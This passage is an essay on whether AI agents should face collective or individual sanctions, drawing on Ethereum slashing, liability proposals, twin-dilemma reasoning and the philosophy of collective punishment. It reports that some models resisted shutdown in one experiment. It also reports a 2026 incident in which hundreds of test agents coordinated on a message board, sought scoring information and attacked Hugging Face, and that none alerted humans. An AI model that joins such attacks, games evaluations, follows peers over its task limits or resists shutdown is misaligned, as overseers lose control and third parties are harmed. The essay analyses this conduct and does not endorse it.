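The rule penalizes isolated mistakes lightly, which is appropriate because nearly every slashing so far appears to have been an accident. According to eth2book.info, the usual cause is an operator running the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online more reliably. Mass slashing could indicate an attack on the chain, so the offenders can lose their entire stake.

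This is best described as a penalty for correlated failure, not collective punishment, because a validator that breaks no rule pays nothing however many others are slashed. But the size of the penalty depends on what others did, so an offender can be charged for harm it did not help to cause. A careless hobbyist who is slashed in the same month as a tenth of the network loses 9.6 ether instead of almost nothing, even with no connection to the other offenders.

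The reason for penalising correlation is relevant to the problem of copies. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that a large operator's mistakes are likely to recur across all its accounts, even if it has split its money among many names. The formula uses the total deposit involved, so splitting the deposit does not reduce the penalty, and nobody has to prove that the accounts share an owner. If all of an operator's accounts fail together, an operator twice as large pays four times as much in total, up to the cap.

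The post also used missed votes to test whether accounts with the same owner fail together. Missed votes are much more common and less serious than contradictory messages. On every measure, validators in the same known group missed votes at the same time more often than otherwise similar validators, by 78% on one measure and 7–13% on three others. The post calls this research preliminary.

*EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed larger penalties for Ethereum validators that go offline when unusually many others do. People who replied to the proposal on a forum pointed out that a software bug or a regional internet failure can also knock out unrelated validators. Home operators would be vulnerable because they cannot afford staff to respond at all hours. Operators in Latin America and Africa, whose votes often arrive late, might have a reason to move elsewhere. A similar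 rule for AI agents could punish unrelated operators for a fault in a model they all use.

Ethereum also has stronger proof of a breach than most providers of AI agents do. Two contradictory signed messages are enough to prove the offense, so a validator can report an offender but cannot frame an innocent validator. An AI agent that reports seeing another agent copy a database usually has much weaker proof. Ethereum's software pays a small reward for including the proof in a block and destroys the forfeited ether, so no outsider receives the whole penalty.

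The formula would do little to deter a single agent from copying the database. If 1,000 agents each deposited 100 credits and only one copied it, that agent's correlation penalty would be 0.3 credits. Such a penalty suits breaches that are dangerous only when many agents commit them, such as overloading a shared server. A single agent can leak an entire database, so leaking needs a large fixed penalty.

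The correlation penalty is also unproven as a deterrent. In the version that eth2book.info describes, small penalties were rounded down to zero, and no validator had paid more than that. The rule shows that a machine can calculate a shared penalty automatically, but not that the penalty improves anyone's behavior.

### Making an owner or an organisation pay

Other proposals try to stop agents from escaping punishment by tying each one to a person or company, which cannot be copied. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting agents, and any agents they create, into a market only if each has a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would put a bond in escrow. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance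 pool. The market could also freeze the agent's assets and revoke its credentials.

Fines can deter more copying when an agent's owner is known, because the owner has more to lose than the deposit. Suppose the provider catches 30% of copiers, traces 90% of those to their owners, and fines each of those owners 150 credits. The expected fine is about 40 credits, more than the 30 credits gained by copying, even if the agent has no deposit and can change its name for free.

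*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object belonging to one or more identified people or organisations. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal documents, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. The proposal also provides for revoking an agent's authority. Participating organisations would admit only registered agents, so an unregistered copy could not do business with them.

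Blycha and colleagues leave open whether an agent's owner should be liable even without fault, which is called strict liability. They worry that without a way to trace, limit and insure the risk, strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all. Leibo and colleagues raise the problem that some agents may have no owner anyone can find. The owner may have died while the agent kept earning enough to pay for its servers, or may be hiding behind shell companies. They compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owner does not appear.

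A platform can deal with most ownerless agents by refusing to admit them. This doesn't work for agents that lose their owner after joining, or for those that operate where nobody checks. A deposit, or a sponsor that remains answerable, would help with the first kind.

When several agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues look to corporate law, in which the firm is liable as a single legal entity and its employees usually are not. Applied to AI agents, this would mean fining the organisation, while its ten agents could go on working. The organisation would also have a reason to find and fix the agent at fault, without the provider having to know which one it was. But if the organisation is just a pool of the agents' own deposits, this differs little from collective punishment, as with the three-person partnership.

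Idowu and colleagues focus on penalizing the offenders. They suggest lowering an agent's reward, removing its tools or communication channels, or excluding it in stages, from closer scrutiny with fewer partners to a permanent ban. As evidence that penalties can work, they cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high together. Penalizing any platform that charged more than the market average reduced this collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. Those algorithms learned directly from the penalty, unlike a language-model agent whose weights stay fixed.

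Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may be arbitrary when agents collude without anyone intending it, because investigators may not know which agents to sanction.

### When individual shares of responsibility do not add up

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, responsibility cannot be divided fairly among individuals. They count a division as fair if it meets four conditions: only members who helped to cause the outcome bear responsibility, no member's share is larger than its ability to foresee the outcome, at least one member has a substantial share, and the shares add up to 100%.

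The trouble arises when people and AI agents react to one another in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the least autonomous AI agent in the loop scores Λ, then for some joint outcomes no member can have a share above 1 − Λ. The shares in a loop of m members can therefore reach 100% only if

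Λ ≤ 1 − 1/m.

Suppose a human trader and two trading agents form such a loop, and Λ is 0.7. Each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. Better records do not reduce that share unless they make the agents less autonomous or more predictable.

Tibebu and Shemtaga write that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. By their own assumptions, that change alone does not solve the problem. It would allow members outside the loop to bear some responsibility, but they cannot foresee the outcome at all, so the second condition still limits their shares to zero. The impossibility disappears only if the group itself bears the responsibility, or if members can answer for things they could not foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that pooling the members' foresight does not remove the impossibility either,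 though it raises the level of autonomy at which it begins.

The result therefore gives some support to fining an organisation, which can bear the missing 10% as a single entity. It gives much less support to punishing every member, because a group's responsibility for an outcome does not determine how much each member deserves to lose. The result also does not apply where people review the agents' work without a loop, or where one agent knowingly copies a database by itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed that their mathematics is consistent by simulating 3,000 artificial groups, but they did not measure any real system.

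Another approach is to arrange the work so that, if harm occurs, several agents could each have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov's *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which six factories take turns dumping waste into one of two nearby lakes. Four loads in one lake kill the fish. Three AI agents control two factories each, one in the first half of the sequence and one in the second. After three loads, at most one lake is still in danger, and two agents each control a factory that could spare it, so if the fish die, either agent could have saved them.

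A provider could do something similar by requiring two agents to approve every bulk export. If both approved the copying, the provider could sanction both for their own decisions without punishing the other eight. It would still have to check that neither had deceived the other.

### Keeping a sanction from spreading

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that societies of AI agents need good institutions more than additional punishment. It recommends that sanctions be understandable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and that researchers test whole systems of rules as well as individual models. It also warns of punishment cascades and of groups that cannot restore cooperation after it breaks down.

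Leibo and colleagues' relational design seems particularly vulnerable to cascades. If an agent may operate only under an approved supervisor, banning a supervisor with 20 agents could stop all 20 from working, including those that had no part in the breach. The agents' own partners could then be affected too.

Whether graded sanctions stay contained depends on how much each agent passes on. Suppose every sanctioned agent passes a quarter of its penalty to each of three others. An offender's penalty of 100 credits then adds 75 credits of penalties at the first step, about 56 at the second, and 300 in total. If each agent instead passes half of its penalty to each of three others, the total grows by 50% at every step until the sanctions have reached the whole network. A provider can avoid this by stopping the sanctions after one step, so that a supervisor's sanction never leads to sanctions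 on anyone else.

The proposals also differ in how easily a provider could undo a mistake. The provider can lift a suspension or end a probation early if it finds from new logs that the agents were not at fault, though it cannot give back the work they lost. A permanent entry in a lineage record is harder to correct, and Ethereum cannot return ether that it has destroyed. A platform that takes deposits from AI agents could hold forfeited money in escrow until the appeal period ends.

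## Copies of one model: one offender or many

Anyone who wants to sanction an AI agent first has to decide what counts as one agent. If the ten agents on the data service are instances of the same model, the provider could see them as ten agents, one of which copied the database, or as a single agent running in ten places. Suspending all ten is collective punishment on the first view and an individual sanction on the second.

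### Four possible targets

The provider could apply a sanction to the model's weights, to one running instance, or to a persistent agent that keeps its memory, tools and name across runs. It could also apply one to a lineage, meaning every agent from the same creator.

| Target | What a sanction could be | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withdrawing or retraining the model | Every instance, including those of unrelated operators |
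| Running instance | Stopping the run | The copier alone, if it is still running |
| Persistent agent | Suspending its account, freezing its funds or removing its tools | Every run that uses the same memory and name |
| Lineage | Closer checks or a ban | Related agents, including some that do not exist yet |

Stopping one run is the narrowest sanction, but many instances finish their task and end before anybody reads the logs. A persistent agent has more to lose, and Leibo and colleagues direct their proposals at such agents rather than at the underlying models. They want each agent to be "addressable", with a stable name that lets others identify it, contact it and hold it to its obligations. Their comparison with a seized ship works less well for a model's weights, because a court that seizes a ship has the only one, while anyone can run another copy of a model whose weights are public.

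Withdrawing a model after one instance's breach is individual punishment if the model itself is the offender. It is collective punishment if each instance is a separate agent and the developer withdraws them all as a deterrent. If the developer withdraws them because they probably share a fault, the withdrawal is a product recall, a form of containment that should end once the developer has fixed the fault.

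A recall makes sense only if the fault is in the weights. To find out, the developer could give fresh instances the copier's task. If most of them copy the database too, the cause is probably the weights or the task. If only instances loaded with the copier's memory copy it, the developer can delete that memory and leave the other nine agents running.

### Shared goals or separate names

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a sanction can deter only if it treats those who share the same goals as one agent and those who don't as separate agents. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, one can take the blame while the other carries on, so a court has to punish both.

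The same reasoning applies to the ten instances. Suppose they all work on one project and care only about its success. A week's work by each is worth 5 credits to the project, and a copy of the database is worth 30. Suspending only the copier for a week costs the project 5 credits, too little to deter the copying, while suspending all ten costs it 50. Suspending the copier for longer would not help if the project could replace it. In Arbel and colleagues' view, the ten instances are one agent, so the larger sanction punishes no innocent party. If each instance instead cared only about its own user's task, suspending the other nine would do nothing to deter the copier.

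Leibo and colleagues treat the choice of unit more as a practical decision for a community. The two approaches can conflict. Ten instances with separate names and accounts would be ten addressable agents, but one agent by Arbel and colleagues' test if they shared a goal. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. On that view, suspending the ten instances is a sanction on their operators, and it is collective only if there is more than one operator.

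Goals are hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances might behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies, though the dramatic wording might also explain the added resistance.

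One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. The company would hold the money and computing power, and courts would sanction it instead of counting the agents inside. Its managing agents would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and badly managed companies would eventually run out of money. These outcomes are predictions, and some subordinate agents might still lose out because of a breach they had no part in.

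Developers already make decisions that depend on whether copies of a model count as one agent or many. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reassure an agent only if the preserved model shares the agent's goals. An agent whose goals depend on its memory of one long project might gain nothing from it.

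### When copies choose alike

When copies of a model tend to make the same choice, a group fine can work as well as an individual one. Suppose two copies can each gain 4 credits by breaking a rule, and the provider fines each of them 6 credits if either breaks it. The table shows one copy's net gain or loss.

| | The other copy complies | The other copy breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| This copy complies | 0 | −6 |
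| This copy breaks the rule | −2 | −2 |

If the two copies choose independently, each does better by breaking the rule whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. But if they are certain to choose alike, either both comply and get 0 or both break the rule and get −2. Neither can then justify breaking the rule by expecting the other to trigger the fine anyway. An individual fine of 6 credits would give each copy the same choice between 0 and −2.

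This argument comes from the philosophical literature on playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. The usual analysis of that game recommends defecting because it holds the other player's choice fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains why that assumption fails when the two choices depend on each other, as they can simply because both players apply the same logic to the same assumptions. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017), that if reasoning determines an answer, every rational player will reach it, so they will all cooperate or all defect.

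Not everyone accepts the conclusion. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that playing against a twin closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to decision theory in 1969. In that problem, a player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box, but only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Some philosophers would take both boxes, because the choice can no longer change what is in the closed box. Others would take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the large prize. The first group would defect against a twin, and the second would cooperate.

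The disagreement matters less for a group fine than for a prisoner's dilemma, because even an agent that holds its twin's choice fixed will comply if it expects its twin to comply. But if that agent expects to break the rule, it will expect its twin to break it too, and then it has nothing to gain by complying. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's would avoid this problem.

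Language models do not reason consistently about how to act toward similar agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which the model was told that the other player was 60% similar to it. In one response, a model treated this as a 60% chance that the other player would reach the same conclusion, and cooperated. In another, a model argued that defecting was better regardless of similarity. A provider therefore can't assume that copies will comply just because they know they are copies.

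### What breaks the correlation

Small differences between copies matter much more in large groups. Suppose that when one copy decides to comply, each of the others independently has a 95% chance of doing the same. With two copies, one that complies loses an average of 0.3 credits to the fine, so complying is better than breaking the rule and losing 2. With ten copies, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine breaks the rule. A copy that complies then loses an average of 2.2 credits, so it would do slightly better to break the rule. With 50 copies, the fine would have to be more than 49 credits to make complying the better choice.

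The reasoning can fail when instances have different roles. *Superrational types* (2018) defines an action as superrationally justifiable if, assuming everyone chooses the same action, no other action would give any player more. This definition applies only when all players have the same actions available. If one instance can export the database and another can only format files, the question "what if we all did this?" has no clear meaning for them.

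Unequal stakes can also lead copies to different choices, even when they reason in the same way. An instance that has nearly used up its computing budget has less to lose from a suspension than one that has just started. Copies can also differ in what they remember. An instance that has read about another's breach can predict a fine that its own compliance can no longer prevent.

Agents could in principle cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's program is identical and otherwise defects. But a language-model agent's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights, so checking that another agent has the same weights would not reveal whether somebody had told it to cheat.

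### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them apart. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and warns that the analysis probably contains mistakes that nobody caught.

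Whether an agent reached the board depended a lot on its situation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with the same weights but easier tasks had less reason to look for help.

Most agents on the board behaved alike. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Shared weights were probably only part of the reason, because the agents could also see what the others were doing, unlike the twins in the philosophical example, who choose without seeing each other's decision. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Participation among the agents on the board was about 20% before it rose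 steeply. If any one agent's breach meant a fine for everyone, the fine would already have been certain by then, and the remaining 80% would have had no reason to hold back, except perhaps to avoid further fines.

The 700 agents do not fit neatly into Arbel and colleagues' scheme either, because they were neither one agent nor wholly separate ones. METR examined 100 that joined at the busiest time. Nearly all wanted information about how the test was scored, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Many therefore seem to have had similar goals, each wanting to succeed itself, rather than one shared goal. Yet some risked failing their own tasks to help other agents, sometimes under pressure, while some got in each other's way.

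Memory does not settle whether instances of a model are one offender or many. One agent handed its notes to a newer instance with the same task and a larger budget. The newer instance called the first agent its predecessor but chose a different name to distinguish itself. Another agent lost part of its memory in a reset and later found messages it could not remember sending. A sanction for its earlier conduct would have fallen on the same persistent agent, but that agent could not have remembered everything it was being punished for.

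OpenAI acted against the internal model's weights. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This looks more like a recall than a punishment. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, but it remained in use, and METR used it for the investigation. If OpenAI had meant to punish models for taking part, it would have had reason to punish both. Cost may also explain why OpenAI treated them differently, since the internal model was a research prototype that it never intended to release.

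The quarantine also made it harder to find out where the fault lay. METR could not run the internal model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Researchers under that restriction could not give new instances the same tasks to see whether they would join again.

### What OpenAI would owe the agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them can have refused. Fewer than 54 of the 533 early users stayed out, and many of the other agents that didn't join may have finished before the attack or arrived too late. METR describes one agent that considered the attack, recognised it as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent showed some restraint by vetoing a plan to email an outsider for access to data, but it was hardly innocent, since it had helped to start the attack.

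Even the agent that refused did not tell a human. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone outside the group, and none did. If agents have a duty to report serious wrongdoing, those that knew about the attack may all have breached it. But some saw no way to report it, and OpenAI could fairly blame them for their silence only if it had given them a way.

OpenAI would owe the others at least an honest attempt to tell them apart from the attackers before it imposed anything meant as punishment. This was feasible, since METR traced 93 of a random sample of 100 messages from the board to the exact action that sent them, and another six to a likely sender. That evidence was good enough for individual findings against many agents, although most of the runs had ended and there was little left to suspend.

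OpenAI can avoid training later models as if every agent on the board had behaved equally badly, though it cannot give a finished instance its time back. Giving all 1,200 agents the same low score would discourage the refusal as well as the attack. OpenAI could instead reward the refusal, penalise the attackers, and leave out the agents that never faced the choice. This would be worth doing whatever the agents' moral status, because an instance that expects the same treatment whether it joins or refuses has no incentive to refuse.

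A recall can still impose losses on innocent instances, so OpenAI would also owe them a way to reverse it. OpenAI encrypted the internal model and did not announce that it had deleted it, so a reversal may still be possible. If later tests showed that the impossible tasks and the open message board were mainly to blame, OpenAI could fix those and let the model run again under supervision.

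## The objection that innocent members are punished, and the replies

The main moral objection to collective punishment is that it makes people suffer for something they did not do. Philosophers have mostly debated it for human groups, such as families, companies and nations. The argument has four steps:

1. Punishing people is justified only if they deserve it.
2. People deserve punishment for a breach only if they were at fault.
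3. Collective punishment falls on some people who were not at fault.
4. Collective punishment is therefore unjustified.

The claim about desert rules out punishing people who don't deserve it, but it does not imply that every guilty person must suffer. Philosophers call this view negative retributivism.

H. D. Lewis's *Collective Responsibility* (1948) is a classic defence of the idea that fault always belongs to individuals. Lewis imagined a burglary involving a habitual criminal, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance who tipped them off, someone who covered their escape and a receiver of the stolen goods. He denied that they share responsibility for a single crime, writing "It is not one crime that we have but many", and held each person guilty only of their own part. If guilt could spread, other people's choices would make us morally better or worse, which he thought absurd.

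Lewis held that innocent members remain innocent, but he did not conclude that nobody may ever penalise them. He rejected the retributive theory of punishment, and he allowed that a teacher may sometimes have to punish an unruly class when the real offenders cannot be found. He considered such penalties expedients, to be used as little as possible because they leave a lingering sense of injustice. Most of Chapkovski's participants felt something similar about the group fine.

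Joel Feinberg's 1968 paper *Collective Responsibility* explains how someone can be liable for a harm without being guilty of it. Normally a person is liable for a harm only if they helped to cause it, their conduct was faulty, and the faulty part of it led to the harm. But the law sometimes makes one person liable for another's fault. If a company insures an employer against dishonest staff, and an employee steals money and disappears, the insurer has to pay even though only the employee is guilty. Feinberg concluded that liability can pass from one person to another but guilt cannot.

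### "They should have prevented it"

One reply is that the other members were at fault, because they could have stopped the offender. Feinberg imagined a man drowning off a beach while a thousand strong swimmers hear his cries and do nothing. He thought all of them were at least open to blame. Each had a duty to try to help unless enough others were already on their way, and nobody was.

Suppose a court fines all thousand swimmers, including one who was asleep behind a sand dune. That swimmer failed to help, but did not know that anyone needed help. The court could answer that the swimmer should have been watching, which would be fair to a lifeguard but not to a holidaymaker. So this reply works only for members who had a duty to act and either knew of the danger or should have known. Lewis would excuse even more people, because he held that people are morally guilty only for conduct they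 themselves thought wrong.

Members who did know may still deserve less than the offender. In another of Feinberg's examples, two men rob a bank. One friend approves the plan, another lends them a gun, a third drives the car, and the driver's uncle hides them on his farm. Under the traditional common law, all six are guilty of the robbery in some capacity. A neighbour who learns of the robbery and says nothing is guilty only of a lesser offence, and so is another who takes a bribe to keep quiet. An acquaintance who notices suspicious bulges in the robbers' pockets and walks on commits no crime, though Feinberg thought him morally blameworthy.

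A court that takes these differences into account imposes individual sanctions of different sizes, not a uniform group sanction. This reply can therefore justify penalising many members of a group, but not giving them all the offender's penalty.

### "They accepted the risk by joining"

People can also agree to bear losses they do not deserve. Feinberg thought it natural for business partners, co-authors and sports teams to share one another's losses, because they already share interests and act together. The law similarly makes people who engage in dangerous activities, such as using explosives or keeping wild animals, pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. Feinberg even accepted some criminal penalties for people who were not at fault, if they could choose whether to take the risk and could do something to reduce it.

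Sailors are a harder case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the US Navy quite often denies shore leave to all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several of them misbehaved. These sailors volunteered, and many probably knew about the practice, but they did not choose their shipmates and cannot resign when they find out what those shipmates are like. Staying in a group shows that a member accepts its rules only if the member could leave without too much hardship. School pupils usually choose neither to join their class nor to stay in it. The encyclopedia adds that the Navy's practice damages morale and usually fails, though it gives no figures.

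Warning a group's members about a collective punishment does not mean that they have agreed to it. *Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment* (Fletcher, 2004) discusses a proposal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that Israel should announce in advance which Palestinian village's houses it would destroy after the next terrorist attack. Dershowitz argued that, after such a warning, the destruction would be the Palestinians' own fault. Fletcher objected that this treats a whole nation as one person and ignores the role of the army that destroys the houses. A villager who opposes the attacks may be unable to stop them, even after the warning.

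Even real consent does not always justify punishing an innocent member. Feinberg imagined a voluntary scheme in which fathers arrange in advance to serve their sons' prison sentences. It might deter some sons and bring families closer, but he thought the disadvantages would far outweigh these benefits. Consent is a much more convincing justification when the member stakes only money they could afford to lose.

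### "The group itself is the wrongdoer"

A third reply is that the punishment is aimed at the group, which did wrong as a group. This requires that a group can be at fault in its own right. Cooper (1968) argued that statements about a group's responsibility do not always reduce to statements about its members. When a schoolmaster blames his grey hair on the third form, he may mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie. But he may be unable to name anyone, and a list of names would not mean the same thing. Critics replied that Cooper had identified a kind of responsibility, but not moral responsibility.

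According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter French distinguished loose collections of people, such as a crowd, from organisations with decision-making procedures. An organisation can bear some responsibility of its own, while in a crowd all of it belongs to individuals. Smiley agrees with critics that groups cannot act or intend in the way moral responsibility is usually thought to require. But she argues that only the Kantian idea of moral responsibility requires this, and that another idea suits groups better.

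To illustrate how a group can be at fault, Feinberg describes an armed man robbing a carriage full of train passengers. If they had rushed him together, they would have overpowered him, though one or two might have been hurt. No single passenger was at fault for failing to be a hero, but the group was badly organised, and in that sense the robbery was partly its fault. If the railway fined the group for its poor resistance, the passengers would have to pay, even though none of them did anything wrong. Feinberg accepted this consequence. Harming a group harms its members, so a group's fault does not by itself justify making its members pay.

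Pasternak (2011), in *The Distributive Effect of Collective Punishment*, separates the question of whether a group is a proper target for punishment from the question of whether it is right to burden its members because the group caused harm. Her example is a proposed academic boycott of Israeli universities over their alleged support for government policies. Even if the universities had acted wrongly and deserved condemnation, a boycott would harm the academics who worked there, including any who had campaigned against those policies.

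Lawford-Smith (2018), in *What's wrong with collective punishment?*, replies that harm to members is not an objection as long as they are punished in their role as members. For example, a boycott could end a university's official partnerships while still letting its academics publish and attend conferences under their own names. A dissenting academic would then lose only advantages that came from the university. This greatly reduces the harm, but roles are not always easy to separate. If the university loses its funding and dismisses the dissenter, the dissenter's children also have less money.

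The punisher's intention also matters. *How to Punish Collective Agents* (2011), a response to the political theorist Toni Erskine, takes up her concern about harming innocent individuals while punishing states. Punishing citizens because their state is guilty is guilt by association, whereas punishing the state in a way that also hurts its citizens is overspill, much like the extravasating punishment that Bentham thought unavoidable. Lewis criticised John Locke for arguing that a victor could execute people who had fought in an unjust war but should leave their property to their families. Lewis pointed out that losing a father may hurt a family much more than losing his property. Even when overspill is unavoidable, the punisher has a reason to choose the penalty that hurts innocent people least.

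It is also unclear what punishing a group would achieve apart from effects such as deterrence. According to the communicative theory associated with the philosopher Antony Duff, punishment aims to bring offenders to feel and express remorse. Wringe (2012), in *Collective agents and communicative theories of punishment*, argues that this theory cannot be extended to companies or nations. He thinks the objection that they lack feelings can be answered. He finds it harder to explain why anyone should care whether a company feels remorse, because the reasons for caring about a person's remorse have no obvious equivalent for a company. If Wringe is right, anyone who wants to punish a group needs another reason, such as deterrence, and has to explain why it outweighs the harm to the dissenters.

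Fletcher accepts that groups can be guilty but denies that collective guilt entails collective punishment. He mentions truth and reconciliation commissions, which offer people immunity in return for a public confession. A guilty organisation could likewise admit what it did, repay its victims and change its rules. This would do much less harm than punishment to members who had opposed the wrong.

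### "It prevents greater harm"

Utilitarians, who judge actions or rules by how much good they do, can reject the claim about desert. They may say that suspending nine innocent members is justified if it prevents enough harm, even though none of the nine deserves it.

In the standard counterexample, associated with the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent person. If the riots would kill twenty people, framing one person would seem to do more good than letting them happen, yet most people think it would be wrong. In *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (1965), McCloskey concluded that consistent utilitarians must accept unjust punishments, and that whether a punishment is just is a separate and more basic question than whether it is useful.

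Utilitarians can reply that framing people does harm that is easy to overlook. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland suggest that it might undermine the rule of law and weaken the sheriff's own respect for it. The notes then change the example so that nobody will ever find out. This removes much of the harm, but the sheriff still seems to act wrongly. Some utilitarians answer that such cases are too far-fetched to count for much, and that a moral theory that always agreed with common opinion could never correct it.

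Rule-consequentialists have a better answer. They ask which general rule would have the best results, and expect officials to follow it even when breaking it looks useful. John Rawls made the best-known argument of this kind in 1955. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), utilitarian reasons justify having a practice of punishment, while decisions within the practice follow retributive rules, which base punishment on what the accused did. Rational Realm's *John Rawls Two Concepts of Rules* contrasts this practice with "telishment", an imaginary institution whose officials may frame an innocent person whenever this would benefit society. Utilitarians would have good reason to reject telishment, because officials could abuse the power and nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty.

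That answer helps less against collective punishment than against telishment, which depends on deception. Binder and Smith, in *Framed*, similarly argue that Bentham's utilitarianism rules out framing the innocent because it rules out deceiving the public. But suppose the sheriff openly announces that he will jail ten people from the culprit's street unless somebody hands over the culprit. He deceives nobody, and everyone knows most of the ten are innocent. Bentham himself was willing to accept collective punishment where it was truly necessary.

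A rule-consequentialist therefore has to decide whether a public rule of this kind would do more good than harm. It usually would not if somebody could identify the culprit at reasonable cost, since an individual sanction deters a breach better than a group sanction of the same size. A firm rule against punishing the innocent might also produce better results than letting officials decide case by case. Dillbary and Miceli argue that those who impose collective punishment often discount or ignore the harm to innocent members. In the earlier example of a copied database, ignoring that harm was enough to make suspending all ten agents look better than an investigation.

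McCloskey would still object. He thought rule-utilitarianism was no more satisfactory than judging each act separately, because it would also permit an unjust practice that was useful enough. Many people share his intuition that the ten residents have a complaint even if the rule saves lives.

We can respect that intuition without ruling out every emergency measure by distinguishing between losing a right and having it overridden. *Innocence Lost* argues that offenders forfeit some of their rights, and that punishing innocent people infringes rights they still have. An infringement can sometimes be justified, but the victim keeps a claim against whoever imposed it. On this view, the sheriff would owe the innocent residents an apology and compensation even if he was right to jail them. A punisher who has to compensate innocent members would also have a reason to find the culprit.

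### "It is liability, not punishment"

Defenders of group sanctions can also reply that these sanctions are not punishment. The law can make an employer pay for an employee's negligence even though the employer does not deserve to suffer, and it does not treat the employer as if they did. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that a burden can rest on a weaker kind of fault when it is lighter than criminal punishment and meant to repair harm.

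On a common view, punishment differs from other burdens because it expresses blame. An insurer that pays for a theft is not blamed for it. Similarly, a school can charge every pupil £5 towards a broken window without blaming any of them, if it tells their parents that it does not know who was responsible. But if it also records "vandalism" in every pupil's file, it falsely blames the innocent ones, whatever it calls the payment.

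Officials may misstate their purpose. In a case reported by the Israel Democracy Institute, the Israeli authorities refused a residence permit to the mother of a man named al-Khatib because of what he had done. They defended the refusal by citing deterrence and parental responsibility. A tribunal found that the real purpose was to punish her for her son's actions. It held that general deterrence could not justify refusing a permit when there was no concrete security risk, rejected the argument from parental responsibility, and ordered a new one-year permit.

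Showing that a measure expresses no blame answers only one objection to it. The mother would have had much the same trouble if the authorities had told her she had done nothing wrong. A severe burden still needs a justification, and calling it liability does not provide one. That label is most convincing when the payment goes to a victim and stops once the loss is covered.

### Using some people to control others

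Another objection is that the threat itself is wrong, even if nobody ever carries it out. In Kantian ethics, it is wrong to treat people merely as a means to somebody else's ends. Threatening innocent people seems to do this, because it uses their possible suffering to control the offender.

Lewis noted two ways in which the threat of punishing a whole class can work. It may deter the troublemakers directly, for instance because they do not want their friends to suffer. In that case the innocent friends are hostages, and nothing they do makes any difference. Alternatively, the threat may lead the rest of the class to enforce discipline on the teacher's behalf, by dealing with the troublemakers in ways the teacher cannot.

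A real duty to police other members can answer the objection in the second case. If a swimming pool docks a lifeguard's pay for ignoring a swimmer in trouble, it holds the lifeguard responsible for a job the lifeguard agreed to do. But the duty has to exist apart from the threat. The pool cannot threaten a customer with a penalty and then say the threat gave the customer a duty to watch.

Being able to prevent a wrong is not enough to create a duty to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses whether those most able to prevent a harm should be held responsible for remedying it, and whether fairness should limit this. A mother may have more influence over her son than anyone else, but the tribunal in the al-Khatib case did not treat the offender's mother as his guard. Friends and relatives also have reasons to be loyal to an offender that a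 paid guard does not have.

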